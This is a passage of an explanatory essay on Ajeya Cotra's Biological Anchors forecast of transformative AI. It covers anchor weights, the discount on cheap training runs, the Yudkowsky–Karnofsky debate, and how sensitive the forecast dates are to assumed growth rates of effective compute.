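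Instead, she gave each of her six anchors a probability of being the minimum compute needed, and left 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
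| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | Higher or unlimited | 10% | 100% |

Cotra treated the long-horizon estimate as a conservative default. It could still be too low if training tends to get stuck on poor solutions, or if the model has to be many orders of magnitude larger than a brain. She saw no strong reason to expect either. She gave an 80% chance that this much compute or less would work, but could understand somebody giving only a one in three chance, which would put that person's median above 10^38 FLOP.

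She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought developers could probably find some shortcuts. If learning a new skill naturally takes months, cutting the horizon to hours or days shortens it by two or three orders of magnitude, and cutting it to seconds or minutes shortens it by five or six. She still gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers thought that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the cost.

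Cotra called these weights the most subjective part of the exercise. But she found that her median date hardly changed when she gave all six anchors equal weight or used only the three horizon estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. In a rough calculation, averaging the six medians on a log scale gives about 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP with her weights and 2 × 10^34 with equal weights. The three horizon estimates alone give 3 × 10^34.

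They don't cancel for early dates. Equal weights would more than triple the weight on the lifetime anchor, and Cotra said they gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years. This is awkward because she trusted the median most, while Open Philanthropy cared most about early dates and its decisions depended more on them.

*Biological Anchors* combines the weights with assumptions about spending, prices and methods, and estimates a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. It assumes that transformative AI would not arrive this century if compute requirements turned out to be higher than the evolution anchor.

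### Ruling out the cheapest possibilities

Cotra also lowered the probability that a very small training run would be enough, because somebody would probably have paid for one already. She told Filan it was "very unlikely" that nobody would have built a transformative model if one had cost $1 million in 2020. The absence of a $30 billion model did not sway her either way, since companies might well not have tried to build one.

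Her calculation gives zero probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, which cost about $1 million. Above that, the share of the original probability she keeps rises steadily on a log scale, reaching half at 10^25 FLOP ($100 million at the same price per FLOP) and all of it at 10^27 FLOP (roughly $10 billion).

This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others. She then lowered the lifetime anchor's weight to reflect the loss. She described the evidence against that anchor as almost a factor of two, although losing 30% is closer to a factor of 1.4.

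Her argument rested on companies' greed and on how rarely new technologies have sudden effects. A model that cheap would have raised AI's yearly contribution to the economy from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and economic growth would have jumped from 3% to 30% with no stage in between.

People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that Cotra overestimated how efficient markets are. She admitted that the discount came close to ruling out their view in advance. Later events partly support them. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million at the price she used. As of 2020, nobody had bought that much computation for a single run, yet companies later competed fiercely to train models of that size. A transformative model would be worth far more than GPT-4, but a company has to believe in advance that the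 run will work, so the discount around $100 million was probably too strong.

Forecasters now have more direct evidence. If the largest training runs are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, and none has produced a transformative model, they can rule out most of the range below that without assuming anything about markets. Someone who began with equal probability on every order of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would now have a median of about 3 × 10^32 instead of 10^30. Her median has risen although the ceiling hasn't changed, but the gap between the largest training runs and her median has shrunk from about seven orders of magnitude in 2020 to three and a half.

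### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks biological quantities are the wrong place to start. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy, he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know brains and chips use energy very differently. He expects brains and AI to use computation just as differently, and thinks comparing the amounts they use looks reasonable only because we don't know how either uses it.

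This is a good objection to treating the brain's computation as a best guess. It is weaker against a ceiling, which needs only one method that works with the stated amount of computation. But it shows that a biological quantity isn't automatically a ceiling. Chips that perform as many FLOP/s as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain draw far more than the brain's 20 watts, so the brain's power use would be a bad ceiling on the power AI needs. Cotra's figures are plausible ceilings mainly because neural networks have kept improving as they have grown.

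So the two men disagree mostly about premise 2, particularly how far networks like GPT-3 would keep improving. Neither disputes premise 1, that a human-like model would be transformative.

On premise 3, they largely agree that developers will look for ways to build AI with less computation. Yudkowsky compares researchers to shoppers who buy where goods are cheapest. People rarely lose knowledge of how to build AI, so he expects the computation needed by the most efficient known method to keep falling. He pictures it falling from the computation of evolution, which people who know nothing about minds might have to repeat, towards that of a single brain, which might be enough for people who know a great deal. On Cotra's figures, evolution took 17 orders of magnitude more computation than one lifetime does, and Yudkowsky says he can't predict how fast knowledge will reduce the amount needed.

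He also doubted that a steady halving time could describe this movement. If methods had halved the compute needed every two to three years, he argued, somebody with 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by using 8 to 16 times as much compute. But researchers in 2006 could barely train networks with more than a few layers, and extra compute might not have helped, as happens with any method that levels off.

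Yudkowsky gives the Open Philanthropy character a strong reply. If Cotra's route would work, her estimate is an upper bound, and cheaper methods make it too high. But if it might fail, the true cost could be higher, and Yudkowsky can't call her estimate a predictable overestimate. He concedes that "there's some justice to that." He thinks biological estimates tell us very little about dates, but for other reasons he expects AGI sooner than Cotra does.

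Karnofsky accepts that the estimates can't pinpoint a date. He contrasts them with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. He uses it to identify probabilities that would be hard to defend, and when 2036 was still 15 years away, he gave these:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
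|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky expected developers to be "swimming in compute" by 2060 and to have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles. Anyone who gave transformative AI less than a 25% chance by then would have to explain why that wasn't enough. The ceiling argument supports lower limits on the probability, like this one, but not upper limits. Karnofsky thought anything above 50% by 2036 was too high because training might need long horizons, good training data might take more than 15 years to assemble, and he saw no reason to expect a completely new kind of AI so soon. Those are reasons to think that the cost is near the ceiling, or that something other than compute will cause delay.

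Cotra's dates fall between a bound and a best guess. In passages quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she says that if her route to transformative AI works, her probabilities should be too low, because there are many other routes. But other distortions raised her probabilities, so she treated the result as a "rough central estimate". Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers still thought her probabilities were too low.

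So far, Karnofsky's view of the methods has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Neural networks have improved well beyond GPT-4, near where Yudkowsky expected the old architecture to stall. This isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because developers also changed how they train models after pre-training. GPT-4.5's disappointing results suggest that increasing size alone would have achieved less.

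Yudkowsky has done better on dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. It credits him with arguing that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better. Deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the later dates could still be right.

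The argument continues. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 post inviting readers to correct him, Yudkowsky says he believes Open Philanthropy's poor timelines controlled funding and crowded out saner views.

### How much the growth rate matters

A forecaster who has settled on a likely cost still needs a growth rate to turn it into a date. If effective compute has to grow by D orders of magnitude and multiplies by g every year, the wait is

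years = D / log10(g)

In 2020, the largest training runs took roughly 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's distribution was a little under 10^35, so *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude.

It also reports that in 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's version of the model with Epoch AI's data. By this account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. Davidson's model had given a median of 2043, and Crox got 2030 using Epoch AI's numbers.

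By comparison, raising the requirement tenfold adds only 1.8 years at the lower growth rate and one year at the higher rate. Cotra's requirement would have had to be more than five orders of magnitude too low to offset the error in growth.

The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, although Cotra and Davidson ignored that training runs were getting longer. Most of the error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Correcting only that forecast, from 30% a year to threefold a year, would raise annual growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold and make the wait 13 years.

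*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes too far when it concludes that the choice of horizon doesn't matter much either. Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. That gap amounts to nearly 13 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which is more than the whole effect of the growth error, and about seven years at 10.7-fold. Smaller changes to the weights matter less. Moving ten percentage points of weight from each of the long-horizon and evolution anchors to the short-horizon anchor lowers the weighted average by 1.9 orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by two to three and a half years.

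The growth figures are open to dispute. The post uses 3.6-fold both for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply only about 2.5-fold growth in effective compute. The threefold gain from better methods is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's more recent guess is tenfold.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Extra years if the requirement is ten times higher |
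|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's assumptions after 2025 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 3.6-fold | Growth that Cotra and Davidson reportedly expected | 22 | 1.8 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's data, as used by Crox | 12 | 1.0 |
| 36-fold | The same growth in physical compute, with tenfold gains from methods | 8 | 0.6 |

Counting from 2020, these rates give dates from 2028 to 2050 for the same requirement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a related criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group. He argued that Cotra's model used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, so its range of dates was too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

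Cotra tested how much some inputs mattered. She told Filan that if companies had been willing to spend $100 billion on a training run immediately, instead of $1 billion, the probability of transformative AI within five years would have risen from 3% to 10%. If spending doubled every year instead of every two and a half years, the probability by 2036 would have risen from 20% to 25%. She said she had "basically nothing to go on" when deciding where algorithmic progress would level off.

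Growth in physical compute could also slow when developers can't afford to spend more. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030, then threefold a year from better methods alone. A model that needs 10^35 FLOP then becomes affordable around 2034 instead of 2032, and one that needs 10^38 FLOP around 2040 instead of 2035. A slowdown therefore makes more difference the closer the compute actually required is to the higher ceilings.

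A good forecast of growth in computing power doesn't help much if the estimate of how much AGI requires is badly wrong. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted supercomputers that fast by 2010. Yudkowsky notes that they arrived in 2008. Moravec had expected AGI at about the same time, but his estimate left out the computing power needed for training.
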